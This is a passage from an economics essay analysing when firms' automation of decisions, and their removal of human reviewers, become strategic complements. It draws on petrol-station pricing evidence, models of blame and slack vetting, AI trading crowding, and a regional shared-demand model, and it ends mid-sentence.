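German petrol stations provide better evidence. They must report their prices to a public database, so a station's software can track every competitor's prices. Pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available in Germany in 2017. Its developers say most users let it set prices without human intervention (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

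Clark, Ershov and two colleagues studied what happened to stations' margins. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

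Stations that adopt the software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of adoption using variation in the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they treated as a sign that the brand's headquarters supported the software. The estimate would be biased if brands promoted the software just when their stations' margins were about to rise for other reasons.

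In their published paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% where all stations adopted, compared with markets where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad gives lower figures that still circulate, 9% on average and 28% where both of two stations adopted.

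The working paper also reports that average margins in two-station markets did not change when only one station adopted the software. This is enough to check for increasing differences. Set margins at 100 when neither station has the software, and let *a* be the margin of a station that adopts alone. If the two stations count equally, the average stays at 100 only if the other station's margin is 200 − *a*.

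| The station's choice | Rival has no software | Rival has adopted |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 100 | 200 − *a* |
| Adopt | *a* | 128 |
| *Gain in margin from adopting* | *a* − 100 | *a* − 72 |

The gain is 28 points larger when the rival has adopted, whatever the value of *a*. Adoption is therefore a strategic complement in terms of margins. The calculation assumes the two stations are alike and compares averages across different markets. It also leaves out how much petrol each station sells, so the result for profits could differ.

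Whether this gives two equilibria depends on a lone adopter's margin. If that margin stays at 100 and the software costs the equivalent of 5 points, a firm loses 5 by adopting alone and gains 23 by adopting after its rival, so the firms face a coordination game. If the margin rises to 110, a firm gains 5 by adopting alone and 33 by adopting after its rival, so adopting is a dominant strategy. Both cases are consistent with the same market averages.

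Clark and Ershov offer a likely mechanism. In markets where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A discount attracts drivers only until the competitor matches it, so a station gains little from cutting its price if the competitor reacts immediately. If only one station has the software, it can still undercut its slower neighbour for a while. Theoretical work has not settled whether algorithms generally have this effect. In simulations, some learn to keep prices high by punishing discounts, while other designs and combinations lead to stronger competition. Stations might also have bought the same software, whose supplier could then coordinate their prices, but the researchers could not observe which software each station used.

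Joint adoption raises the petrol stations' margins at drivers' expense, whereas the fast traders bear the cost themselves. A station owner would therefore have no reason to want the old equilibrium back, and a regulator who consulted only the industry would hear of no problem.

### Volume

AI makes it quick to write a loan application, an insurance claim or a complaint, but a human reviewer still needs time to read each one. If the lender with 1,000 applications a day starts to receive 3,000, it needs 600 hours of officers' time a day instead of 200, although it may make no more loans. An AI system can decide the extra 2,000 cases at little cost, so automating saves more as volume rises.

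Higher application volume makes automation more profitable, but it creates strategic complementarity only if rivals' automation causes the increase. If applicants would send more applications anyway because they have AI themselves, each lender's gain from automating rises by the same amount whatever its rivals do. Like a subsidy to automation, this can push an industry past an existing tipping threshold but cannot create one.

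Rivals that automate could increase the number of cases a firm has to decide in two ways. First, borrowers who get instant answers from automated lenders may apply to ten lenders instead of two, and lenders that still use loan officers receive those applications too. Second, rivals may send the firm more cases themselves. After a road accident, for example, one driver's insurer often tries to recover its costs from the other driver's insurer. If the first insurer automates its demands, it can pursue sums that were once too small to be worth claiming, and the second insurer has to answer every demand.

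Both accounts are conjecture. Supporting the first would require evidence that applications to lenders with human officers increase when other lenders automate, and not just when applicants get better software. More applications need not end human review, since a lender could charge a fee, limit repeat applications or use AI to sort files before officers read them.

### Reviewers and the tools they use

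Lenders that employ credit officers hire from the same labour market. If most lenders stop training junior officers, the rest will eventually struggle to hire experienced people. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would have the same effect. Human review then becomes more expensive for the remaining lenders because others have given it up, so they gain more from automating.

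In the short run, rivals' automation lowers a firm's own gain from automating. If nine of ten lenders dismiss their 25 officers each, 225 experienced people are looking for work, and the tenth lender can hire them cheaply. The cost of keeping human oversight would rise only years later, as those officers retired with few successors. A study that followed wages for a year or two after a wave of automation could therefore find strategic substitutes in a market where firms' automation decisions are strategic complements in the long run.

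The effect on tools has no such delay. Suppose software for reviewing credit files costs its supplier 10 million a year to maintain, and the lenders who use it share this cost equally. Ten users would each pay 1 million, but two would each pay 5 million. Each lender that stops using the software raises the price for the rest, and the supplier may withdraw it while some lenders still use it. The same arithmetic applies to training courses, professional bodies and other fixed costs shared by lenders with reviewers.

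Data are lacking on whether rivals' automation reduces the supply of skilled people a firm can hire. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a related loss, in which people who rely on AI become worse at judging for themselves. This loss matters mainly because it makes automation harder to reverse. It happens within each institution, through disuse, so it can occur without a shortage of people to hire.

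### Blame, liability and slack vetting

Managers who choose differently from their peers stand out when something goes wrong. Suppose that a lender's decisions cause a scandal in one year out of ten whether people or AI make them. The board then dismisses the responsible manager with a probability equal to the share of rivals that chose the other system, and dismissal costs the manager 50. If a share *s* of rivals has automated, a manager who automates expects to lose 0.1 × 50 × (1 − *s*), and one who keeps reviewers expects to lose 0.1 × 50 × *s*. The manager's gain from automating is therefore

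5*s* − 5(1 − *s*) = −5 + 10*s*.

Fear of blame alone thus produces two stable equilibria with a threshold of 50%, even though neither system works better. It gives managers a reason to keep oversight while most rivals have it and to avoid it once most have dropped it. These payoffs are the manager's and not the owners', so a firm could end up with a system its owners would not have chosen.

Legal liability could also make automation more attractive as rivals automate, if courts judged a firm's care by what is usual in its industry. A lender that automated early would then face more legal risk than one that automated late, which could cite common practice in its defence. Legal duties that don't depend on industry practice weaken this effect. For example, the AI Act's requirement of human oversight for credit scoring still applies if most banks ignore it, though it would give little protection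 if authorities stopped enforcing it.

Banking before the 2008 financial crisis offers some evidence that standard practice puts pressure on those who depart from it. Banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula called the Gaussian copula, which estimates how likely many borrowers are to default together. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) draws on Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears's interviews with people in the industry. Dissatisfaction with the formula was widespread by 2006, but traders who wanted to use something else had trouble persuading their own risk controllers that their positions were safe. The interviews concern a pricing formula, not the removal of human reviewers, and they do not measure how the pressure grew with the number of users.

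Tenev, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, also models why people stop checking a popular tool. A manager employs many workers, and a share *h* of them can use a new technology that may be flawed. These workers can first spend effort vetting it, which gives them a useful but imperfect signal of whether it works. The manager cannot see who made the effort. Workers who use the technology get a pay rise before anyone knows whether it works, so only the threat of dismissal makes them vet it.

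The manager's threat to dismiss workers for failure stops being credible when too many of them use the same tool. A manager can replace a few workers cheaply from nearby, but each further replacement costs more because the firm has to look farther away or retrain people. Tenev proves that there is a cutoff for *h*. Below it, the manager can credibly promise to punish failure, and workers can be expected to vet the technology. Above it, the manager would have to dismiss too many workers. The workers know this, so they all use the technology without vetting it. Even a worker who discovers a flaw keeps using it, because the pay rise is certain and the manager won't punish them.

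In an invented example, a worker produces 1 without the tool, 1.2 with a good one and nothing with a bad one. The tool is good with probability 0.9, and a worker who vets it reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. Tenev's formulas then give an expected output of 1.152 for each worker who vets the tool and acts on the result, and 1.08 for each who uses it blindly. If the cutoff is 60% of the staff, output per head across the firm falls from about 1.09 when 60% have access to about 1.05 when 61% do.

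The result requires anonymity. If the firm announced that it would always dismiss the most senior person in any group that failed, that person would vet the tool. The next most senior would then be first in line and would vet it too, and so on until nobody was left in the group. Paying workers for results would also remove the problem, provided the results were known before the workers were paid.

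The complementarity in this model is only among workers in one firm. It matters for oversight because a lender may keep its credit officers and still lose their scrutiny once all of them rely on the same system. The model could be extended to rivals. Tenev compares the mechanism to bank rescues, where banks that expect help in a general crisis have a reason to take the same risks. A supervisor might likewise suspend lending at one bank with no human review, but could hardly do so at every bank. Each rival that automated would then lower a bank's chance of being punished for automating. This would give banks a reason to automate even if they doubted that automation was safe, as long as they believed the authorities could not punish everyone.

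### Learning from rivals

A lender unsure whether AI can judge credit may learn from rivals that try it. It has more reason to automate if their losses stay low but less if their losses rise, so a rival's automation does not always raise the gain from automating. The prospect of learning can even delay every lender, because each would like another to go first and bear the losses if the AI fails. This makes automating now a strategic substitute among lenders that can wait. Once the results are known, a lender learns little more from later changes in the number of rivals that automate.

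The effect lasts longer if AI learns directly from other firms' decisions. A supplier may use results from many lenders to improve the system it provides to all of them, so each new customer makes the product better for the rest. This kind of complementarity is common in shared technologies, although the supplier may take part of the benefit by raising its price.

Language models add another possibility because they learn from what people and firms have done. Economists have recently modelled firms that delegate decisions either to people or to language models trained on others' strategic behaviour. These language models get their information from other players' equilibrium actions rather than directly from the underlying facts. The firms play a beauty contest, a game in which each player wants to choose something close to what the others choose, so a system that has learned others' habits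 is useful. If rivals delegate to similar systems, their choices may become easier to predict, which would raise a firm's own gain from delegating.

In a beauty contest, firms' actions are complements by assumption, so a firm wants to raise its price if others raise theirs. Their decisions about whether to automate price-setting could still be substitutes, so complementarity in those decisions needs its own proof. Once most firms copy one another, a firm with people who study the market itself may know something that no other firm does. Automation can also degrade the data it depends on. If AI learned to judge loans from officers' decisions and most officers are gone, its newer training data consist increasingly of other machines' choices. Similarly, people have posted far fewer questions and answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow since they gained access to chatbots trained partly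 on such forums.

### What makes automation less attractive as it spreads

Investment funds face the strongest case of substitution. They seek alpha, the return above what the market pays for the risk they take, by spotting a pattern in prices before others trade on it and remove it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, argue that AI funds tend to find the same patterns because they learn from similar data with similar methods. The more AI funds there are, the sooner each pattern disappears.

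They measure this by the time a pattern takes to lose half its excess return,

half-life = ln 2 / (*θ* + *δ*),

where *θ* is the rate at which the pattern would fade anyway and *δ* is the extra rate due to AI trading. They set *θ* at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. With 70% of institutions using AI, they arrive at about 18 months. For that, the total rate must be about 0.0385, so AI trading would add 0.0265, more than twice the natural rate. These are results of a calibrated model, and the portfolios and fund returns that Meng and Chen use to illustrate it are simulated.

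Faster decay hurts funds with human analysts as well. It makes automation a substitute because it hurts AI funds more. People make more independent judgements, so their trades overlap less. In the model, a fund's gain from using AI is

*A*(*φ*) − *c* + *γ*(*φ* − *d*),

where *φ* is the share of institutions with AI, *A*(*φ*) is the trading advantage of AI, which falls as *φ* rises, and *c* is its cost. The last term is the fear of blame again. A manager suffers for being out of line with peers, *γ* is the strength of that pressure, and *d* is the level of adoption at which it changes sign.

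Whether the industry can tip depends on whether career pressure outweighs crowding. Suppose *A* = 6 − 5*φ*, *c* = 3 and *d* = 0.5. With weak career pressure, *γ* = 2, the gain is 2 − 3*φ*, and the industry settles with two thirds of funds using AI. With strong career pressure, *γ* = 9, the gain is −1.5 + 4*φ*, and there are two stable equilibria, one in which no fund uses AI and one in which all do. Crowding is equally severe in both cases, but in the second, managers adopt AI despite it because they don't want to be the exception.

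Seven weeks earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen had described the adoption of AI in financial markets as a supermodular game. They argued that adoption by some funds encourages adoption by others because predictions come true partly when many funds act on them, managers fear that being different will hurt their careers, and a fund can trade more cheaply when others follow similar strategies. They say this complementarity holds at every level of adoption, which is hard to reconcile with a trading advantage that shrinks as adoption grows. The two papers are consistent only if these three effects always outweigh the shrinking advantage, and that depends on how large each effect is, including how much managers fear for their careers.

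The earlier paper does use real data, from the quarterly reports in which large American investors list their shareholdings. If AI funds make the same mistakes, their returns should differ from one another about as much in a crisis as in calm times. Meng and Chen found that the ratio of crisis to calm differences was 1.08 for AI users, statistically indistinguishable from 1, and 1.41 for other institutions. They concede that this is a weak test because the data are quarterly and cover few crises. The test also concerns whether AI funds behave alike, which is compatible with both crowding and complementarity.

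The same crowding could occur in business strategy outside finance. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* asks whether AI systems that search very quickly for profitable market positions would soon leave none for anyone. A firm with an unusual human strategist might then do well because its rivals had automated.

Scarcity could also let firms charge more for human review. Suppose each of ten lenders has 50 applicants a day who have unusual circumstances and would pay 100 to have a person read their file. While all ten employ officers, competition keeps the fee near zero. If nine automate, the tenth could attract all 500 of these applicants and earn up to 50,000 a day, for 100 hours of officers' work. Its gain from automating would fall by the profit on that business. The industry would probably be mixed, with a few lenders specialising in human review, as some banks already do for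 wealthy clients. The premium is also conjecture, and only customers able to pay it would benefit.

### Models, data and conjecture

A firm responds to the sum of these effects, so a strong substitute in one channel can cancel a complement in another. The evidence for each is uneven:

| Channel | Formal model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes. Biais and colleagues find complements under some conditions and substitutes under others | On the frequency and cost of races, but not on whether rivals' speed raises the gain |
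| Pricing | Simulations and theory, with mixed results | Yes. Margins at German petrol stations rose only where all local rivals adopted |
| Volume | None here beyond arithmetic | None, so conjecture |
| Supply of reviewers and tools | For loss of skill inside institutions, but not for a shared labour market | None on the shared supply, so conjecture |
| Blame | Yes, as career pressure in Meng and Chen | Interviews about a pricing formula |
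| Liability | None here | None, so conjecture |
| Learning from rivals | Yes, for language models trained on others' actions, but with complementary actions assumed | None on the gain from delegating |
| Slack vetting | Yes, among workers in one firm | Illustrative cases only |
| Crowded trading signals (substitute) | Yes, in Meng and Chen | Mostly simulated |
| Premium for human review (substitute) | None here | None, so conjecture |

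Only the petrol study makes the comparison needed to test for complementarity, between what happens when one rival automates and when all do. The study covers software that sets the price of a standard product many times a day. Its result is weak evidence about lenders, insurers or hospitals, because a firm can correct a bad petrol price within minutes, while a bad loan may last for years.

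## A full model: shared demand and the replacement of human teams

When a lender dismisses its 25 credit officers, local restaurants, accountants and gyms lose some of the officers' spending and find it harder to afford staff of their own. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) builds a complete model on this link. Service firms in one region choose between a salaried team that works with AI and AI that does most of the work for a fee per use. The firms need not compete with one another for a law firm's layoffs to hurt a design studio, because the laid-off staff may have been the studio's customers, or their spending may have supported those customers.

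The static part of the model is enough to produce two equilibria. Banerjee and Wang also study firms that look ahead and a system of transfers that would bring back lost teams.

### Fixed payroll against a fee for each job

A firm that keeps its team pays *ℓ* people a wage *w*, however many customers it has. An automated firm replaces a share *d* of the team with AI, so it still pays (1 − *d*)*ℓ* people and also pays an outside supplier each time it uses the AI. Firms that keep their teams use AI too, but spend a smaller part of their revenue on it.

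Suppose a firm with a team charges 100 for a job and pays 20 in AI fees, while an automated firm charges 60 and pays 30. After fees, the firm with a team keeps 80% of its revenue (*bₕ* = 0.8) and the automated firm keeps 50% (*bₐ* = 0.5). The difference, *κ* = *bₕ* − *bₐ* = 0.3, is the team's margin advantage. Banerjee and Wang assume *κ* is positive, an assumption that suits services whose customers pay extra for work that people have checked or tailored.

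Customers spend the same amount *M* at a firm whether or not it has a team, so a firm that charges more does fewer jobs. Profits are therefore

with a team: *bₕM* − *wℓ*

if automated: *bₐM* − *w*(1 − *d*)*ℓ*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from keeping a team,

*G* = *κM* − *dℓw*.

The gain from keeping a human team, *G*, is the extra margin the team earns minus the payroll that automation would save, so the gain from automating is −*G*. The extra margin grows with sales but the payroll saving doesn't, so a firm keeps its team only if the market is large enough. If AI can replace 70% of the team, sales must exceed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times the full payroll for the firm to keep it.

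### How one firm's payroll becomes another firm's sales

Sales depend on what the other firms do. Let *x* be the share of firms that keep their teams. Employment per firm is then

*L*(*x*) = *ℓ*(1 − *d* + *dx*).

Customers outside the region spend a fixed amount *M̄* on its services, and residents spend a share *μ* of their income on them. If the firms' owners all live elsewhere, residents' income is just the wage bill, and each firm's market is

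*M*(*x*) = *M̄* + *μwL*(*x*).

If residents own a share *θ* of the firms, they also spend part of the profits. Profits depend on sales, so *M* now appears on both sides of the equation. Solving for it gives

*M*(*x*) = [*M̄* + *μ*(1 − *θ*)*wL*(*x*)] / [1 − *μθb*(*x*)],

where *b*(*x*) = *bₐ* + *κx* is the average share of revenue left after AI fees.

The gain from keeping a team, *G*(*x*) = *κM*(*x*) − *dℓw*, rises with *x* because each additional team puts more wages into the local market. Those wages raise every firm's sales, but a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar, while an automated firm keeps 50 cents. The nine-firm example worked the same way, since a rival's automation hurt every firm but hurt firms with reviewers more.

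Wages can work against this effect. More teams mean more competition for skilled staff, which raises their pay and makes each team more expensive. Banerjee and Wang therefore assume that the demand effect is larger than the wage effect,

*κM*′(*x*) > *w*′(*L*)(*dℓ*)²,

so that *G* rises with *x* throughout. If wages are fixed, the right-hand side is zero and the condition always holds.

### One equilibrium or two

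Their first proposition sorts regions by the sign of *G* when no other firm has a team, *G*(0), and when all the others do, *G*(1):

| Condition | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| *G*(0) > 0 | All firms keep their teams, and doing so is a dominant strategy |
| *G*(1) < 0 | All firms automate, and doing so is a dominant strategy |
| *G*(0) < 0 < *G*(1) | Both of these are stable equilibria, with an unstable one between them at the share *x*\* where *G*(*x*\*) = 0 |

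In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), automation also reduces the demand that firms share, but automating is a dominant strategy and there is only one equilibrium.

A worked example shows the third case. Suppose the wage is fixed, all owners live outside the region, and residents spend half their income on local services (*μ* = 0.5). When all firms have teams, each one's sales are *q* = 2.5 times its payroll. Taking a full team's payroll as the unit, wages then provide 0.5 of these sales and outside customers provide 2.0. With *d* = 0.7, a firm's profits are:

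| The firm's choice | All others keep teams (*M* = 2.5) | All others automate (*M* = 2.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the team | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Automate | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| *Gain from automating* | *−0.05* | *+0.055* |

A firm loses 0.05 if it automates alone, and once all firms have automated, a firm loses 0.055 if it alone rebuilds its team. The gain from switching is zero at *x*\* = 0.52, so the tipping threshold is reached when about 48% of firms have automated.

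All firms earn 1.00 in the equilibrium with teams and about 0.78 in the automated one. Banerjee and Wang's second proposition states that every firm earns more in the equilibrium with teams whenever both equilibria exist. With a fixed wage, the proof takes two steps. If the others have teams, a firm earns more with a team than without one (1.00 against 0.95), because otherwise it would drop its team and there would be no equilibrium with teams. An automated firm also earns more when the others have teams than when they are automated (0.95 against 0.775), because the market is larger. If wages can fall, automation by all firms also makes each firm's remaining staff cheaper. Banerjee and Wang prove that firms still earn more in the equilibrium with teams, provided that automated firms do not operate at a loss.

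### How narrow the range is

With a fixed wage and outside owners, setting *G*(0) and *G*(1) to zero gives two cutoffs for the share of the team that AI replaces:

*d₁* = *κq* / (1 + *κμ*) and *d₂* = *κq*.

In the example, *d₁* is about 0.65 and *d₂* is 0.75. All firms keep their teams if AI can replace less than 65% of a team, and all firms automate if it can replace more than 75%. Two equilibria exist only between these thresholds, a range of about ten percentage points.

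The upper cutoff is 1 + *κμ* times the lower one, here 1.15 times, whatever the size of the market. If every other firm cuts its payroll by a dollar, each firm's sales fall by 50 cents, which reduces the advantage of having a team by 30% of 50 cents, or 15 cents. A firm that cuts its own payroll by a dollar saves the whole dollar, several times the effect of other firms' choices, so those choices matter only when the firm's own choice between keeping and replacing its team is already close. Even complete automation shrinks the market by just 14%, from 2.5 to 2.15, because most customers live elsewhere.

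A change in the price of AI can move a region out of the range. Suppose AI fees halve, so that a firm with a team pays 10 for each job and an automated firm pays 15. They now keep 90% and 75% of their revenue respectively, and the margin advantage falls from 0.30 to 0.15. If sales with teams are still 2.5 times payroll, the cutoffs fall to about 0.35 and 0.375. With *d* = 0.7, automation is now a dominant strategy. At the original fees, a drop of only about 8% in outside customers' spending can have the same effect.

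The first version of the paper, from August 2026, included some rough figures for the United States, which the revised version leaves out. In professional, scientific and technical services, firms took in about $2.67 trillion in 2022 and paid out $1.02 trillion in wages, so *q* = 2.61. For the local feedback, Banerjee and Wang used a 2010 study by the economist Enrico Moretti of how many local jobs each new job supports. If each new job leads to *m* jobs in total, counting itself, they set *μ* = 1 − 1/*m*. They had no measurement of the margin advantage and simply assumed three values:

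| Scenario | Margin advantage *κ* | Local feedback *μ* | Sales-to-payroll ratio *q* | *d₁* | *d₂* | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.08 | 0.51 | 2.43 | 18.7% | 19.4% | 0.8 points |
| Central | 0.15 | 0.61 | 2.61 | 35.9% | 39.2% | 3.3 points |
| High | 0.20 | 0.72 | 3.15 | 55.1% | 63.0% | 7.9 points |

Even with high feedback, the range is less than eight percentage points wide. Banerjee and Wang also tried four values of *d* with the central figures. All firms keep their teams at 0.04 and 0.16, all automate at 0.42, and there are two equilibria only at 0.375.

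More recent estimates of the local multiplier would narrow the range further. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, used more detailed industry data and separated short-run from long-run effects. They estimated long-run multipliers of 1.3 to 1.8 for local labour markets, about a quarter lower than earlier studies typically found. A multiplier of 1.5 makes *μ* about 0.33 and shrinks the central range from 3.3 percentage points to 1.9. They found higher multipliers for high-technology jobs, close to 3 in areas that already have many such jobs. A multiplier that high would give a range of about 3.6 points.

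These conversions are rough. Bartik and Sotherland explain that a job multiplier combines local workers' spending with orders to local suppliers, the productivity gains of a larger city, and the higher rents and wages that come with growth. The fixed-wage version of Banerjee and Wang's model, which produces these cutoffs, includes only local workers' spending.

Studies of layoffs have the same difficulty. In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2020) compared German regions where a plant laid off many workers with similar regions where none did. The affected regions lost many more jobs than those cut in the original layoff, which is consistent with a fall in local demand. But the further losses were especially large in the same broad industry as the plant. Laid-off workers cut back on all kinds of purchases, so lost spending alone would not explain this pattern,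 and disrupted suppliers or lost expertise may matter more. In *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, vom Berge and Schmillen (2023) used the exact locations of German establishments and concluded that local spillovers reduce the effect of mass layoffs. Freed workers may, for example, help nearby firms that want to hire. The direction of the total effect is therefore disputed even for ordinary layoffs.

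### What widens or narrows the range

Each row below makes one change to the worked example. The results follow from Banerjee and Wang's formulas.

| Change | *d₁* | *d₂* | Equilibria at *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.75 | Two |
| Wages fall by 0.5% for each 10% fall in employment | 0.68 | 0.75 | Two |
| Displaced workers quickly replace half their lost earnings | 0.70 | 0.75 | Two, but only just |
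| Automated firms also pay a fixed AI fee of 5% of a team's payroll | 0.70 | 0.80 | Two, but only just |
| Residents own all firms, with the same sales when all keep teams | 0.60 | 0.75 | Two |
| Residents own all firms, with the same outside demand | 0.80 | 1.00 | One, with teams |

Flexible wages are the greatest threat to the automated equilibrium because they would let a firm rebuild its team cheaply from other firms' former staff. In the example, a firm acting alone would do this once wages had fallen by a little over 8%, a small drop for a labour market that has lost 70% of its jobs. However, wages may take time to adjust, and skilled workers may move away rather than accept a cut.

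The condition that makes *G* rise throughout is even stricter. It holds up to *d₂* only if wages fall by no more than about 0.5% for each 10% fall in employment. Two equilibria can exist somewhat beyond that limit, but the first proposition no longer applies. Banerjee and Wang are right that flexible wages do not rule out the trap, but in this example it can occur only if wages barely respond to employment.

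New jobs for displaced workers also narrow the range, because they reduce the loss of spending. If workers quickly replace more than about 52% of their lost earnings, the automated equilibrium at *d* = 0.7 no longer exists. A dismissed credit officer who takes a remote job with a firm in another city keeps up local demand only if the officer stays and spends the pay at home. Benefits financed from outside the region also support local demand, because recipients spend part of them locally.

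If residents own all the firms, automation shrinks the market from 2.5 to 2.0, more than it did with outside owners, and the lower cutoff falls to 0.60. Local demand falls because automated firms pay half of their revenue to AI suppliers outside the region, compared with a fifth for firms with teams. The payroll cuts themselves don't reduce it, since each dollar of saved wages becomes a dollar of profit for residents, who in the model spend the same share of both.

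That comparison holds sales at 2.5 when all firms have teams, so it assumes outside customers spend less than before. If they still spend 2.0, the owners' spending enlarges the market and raises the cutoffs to 0.80 and 1.00. The range is twice as wide as in the original example, but a region where AI can replace 70% of a team now falls below that range and keeps its teams. Local ownership can therefore make two equilibria possible over a wider range of technologies while protecting the teams in a particular region.

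A fixed fee, such as a subscription to an AI service, reduces what a firm saves by automating. If firms' owners live outside the region, the fee raises the gain from keeping a team by the same amount whatever other firms do, so both cutoffs move up. If the owners live in the region, the fee also strengthens the complementarity, because it takes money out of the region, some of which residents would have spent there. Banerjee and Wang also add workers whom firms pay by the job, whose wages support local demand too. This widens the range between the cutoffs somewhat, because more of each dollar of sales stays in the region.

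Large enough differences among firms rule out multiple equilibria, as Ciccone and Costain's formula would suggest. If keeping a team costs firm *i* an extra *εᵢ*, the share *x* of firms with teams must satisfy *x* = *F*(*G*(*x*)), where *F*(*G*) is the share of firms whose extra cost is below *G*. In the worked example, *G* rises by only 0.105 as *x* goes from zero to one. If firms' extra costs are spread evenly over a band wider than 0.105, or about a tenth of a team's payroll, the slope of the right-hand side stays below one, so there is only one equilibrium. Law firms, clinics and design studios in the same city probably differ by more than that.

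Some firms may gain from automating regardless of what other firms do, because AI earns them at least as good a margin as a team would. Banerjee and Wang call this offensive automation, as opposed to defensive automation, which pays only in a shrunken market. The wages lost to offensive automation in one service can set off defensive automation in another. In the example, if more than about 48% of firms automate offensively, and their teams are the same size as everyone else's, the rest follow. This may be the most plausible way for the mechanism to matter, since only the firms that follow have to be close to indifferent at the start.

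### The original big push

The paper's title refers to a theory of why poor countries stay poor. In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that many industries could profitably build factories together even if none could do so alone, because each industry's workers would buy the others' goods. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, worked out when this argument holds.

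Shared demand doesn't always produce two equilibria. Suppose a firm adds to the demand for other firms' goods only through its profits, which its owners spend. A firm that loses money by building a factory then reduces total income, which makes a second factory even less profitable than the first. If no firm wants to build alone, there can't be another equilibrium in which they all build. Two equilibria are possible only if an investment can help other firms even when it loses money for the firm that makes it.

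Wages can provide that help. In their second model, cottage producers make one unit of a good per worker at a wage of 1. A factory needs *F* workers to set it up, after which it makes *α* units per worker. People dislike factory work, so the wage there is 1 + *v*. When total income is *y*, and people spend it equally on all goods, a factory's profit is

*y*(1 − (1 + *v*)/*α*) − *F*(1 + *v*).

With 100 workers for each good, *α* = 2, *v* = 0.2 and *F* = 36, a lone factory faces an income of 100 and loses 3.2. If every industry builds a factory, each one uses the other 64 workers to make 128 units and pays wages of 120, for a profit of 8. Despite its loss, the lone factory pays its workers more than they earned before, and they spend the difference on other industries' goods.

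Two equilibria exist in this example if *F* is between 33.3 and 40. Without the wage premium, a lone factory would lose money only if *F* were above 50, and factories in every industry would make a profit only if *F* were below 50, so the range would vanish, as in the first model.

Banerjee and Wang reverse the roles of the two technologies. In the original model, the new technology has the fixed cost and pays the higher wages, so adopting it requires coordination. In their model, the old technology has the fixed cost, a salaried team, and firms have to coordinate to keep it. Cheaper factories end the trap in the original model, whereas cheaper AI eliminates the equilibrium that firms prefer.

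Both models depend on local customers. Murphy and colleagues accept that if trade were costless, a factory could sell to the whole world and would not depend on local workers' spending, but they cite evidence that home markets mattered in practice. In countries with more than 20 million people, domestic demand accounted for 72–74% of the growth in industrial output from the early 1950s to the early 1970s, and even in export-oriented South Korea it accounted for 53% between 1955 and 1973. But a region within a country is much more open to trade than the country itself, and firms can deliver many of the services AI does best, such as programming, design and accounting, from anywhere.

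### Payroll is not the same as oversight

Banerjee and Wang's teams resemble human oversight in one respect. The first version of their paper mentions human verification as one thing that could make a team's work more valuable to customers, and describes the alternative as unattended automation. A lender that can explain refusals to customers, and whose officers catch bad loans, might well have this kind of margin advantage.

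However, the firms depend on one another only through the wages they pay, regardless of the work their employees do. A firm could replace its reviewers with equally well-paid salespeople without changing local demand. If it moved the reviewers' jobs to another country, oversight would continue, but local demand would fall as much as if it had dismissed them. An automated firm in the example keeps 30% of its staff. For a lender with 25 officers, that would leave seven or eight, more than enough to check a 5% sample. The model does not cover whether they would have the time and authority to stop a bad decision.

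The mechanism is also weakest when firms remove only oversight. Suppose reviewers account for 5% of payroll, and each firm in the region decides only whether to keep them. With *q* = 2.5 and *μ* = 0.5, firms are nearly indifferent only if the reviewers' margin advantage is about 0.02. The upper cutoff is then 1% above the lower one, so there are two equilibria only if reviewers' share of payroll is between about 4.95% and 5%. Shared demand can create a noticeable trap only if automation replaces much of the workforce.

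The relevant group of firms is also different. A national bank deciding whether to keep its credit committees watches other banks, but most of their staff live far from its customers. In this model, it would have more reason to watch the other employers in its customers' towns. A banking regulator that made every bank keep its reviewers would do little to prevent the trap if hospitals, law firms and shops in those towns automated.

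A result for one region does not carry over to the whole economy, because the model treats outside demand as fixed and AI fees as lost to the region. If every region automates, those fees become income for AI companies' staff, shareholders and suppliers, and part of it may return as outside demand. A region that hosts an AI company could gain. How much returns, and to which regions, depends on who owns the AI companies and what those owners buy, which the model leaves out.

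Another part of the original big push model may fit oversight better. Murphy and colleagues describe a railway that only industrial firms would use. Each firm that industrialises helps to cover the railway's fixed cost, so the railway may be worth building only if many firms do. They point out that this mechanism works even in a completely open economy, and include training facilities among their examples. The review software and training courses that lenders share have the same cost structure. Here it does matter that the staff are reviewers, because a lender that hired salespeople instead would not help to pay for a course in credit review.

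## When automation pays whatever rivals do

Suppose that replacing a worker with AI saves a firm 30, but the loss of that worker's spending costs the industry 50 in sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and keep the worker. If two firms split the market equally, each bears only 25 of the loss it causes, so it gains 5 by replacing a worker, whatever the other firm does. If both replace a worker, each ends up 20 worse off than if neither had.

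In the layoff-trap model, which Banerjee and Wang describe as the closest to their own, automating is a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays each firm to automate whatever its rivals do. The industry therefore has no tipping threshold and no second stable state that a shock could push it into.

### How much each firm automates

An industry has *N* identical firms with equal numbers of tasks. A person costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Displaced workers recover a share *η* of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

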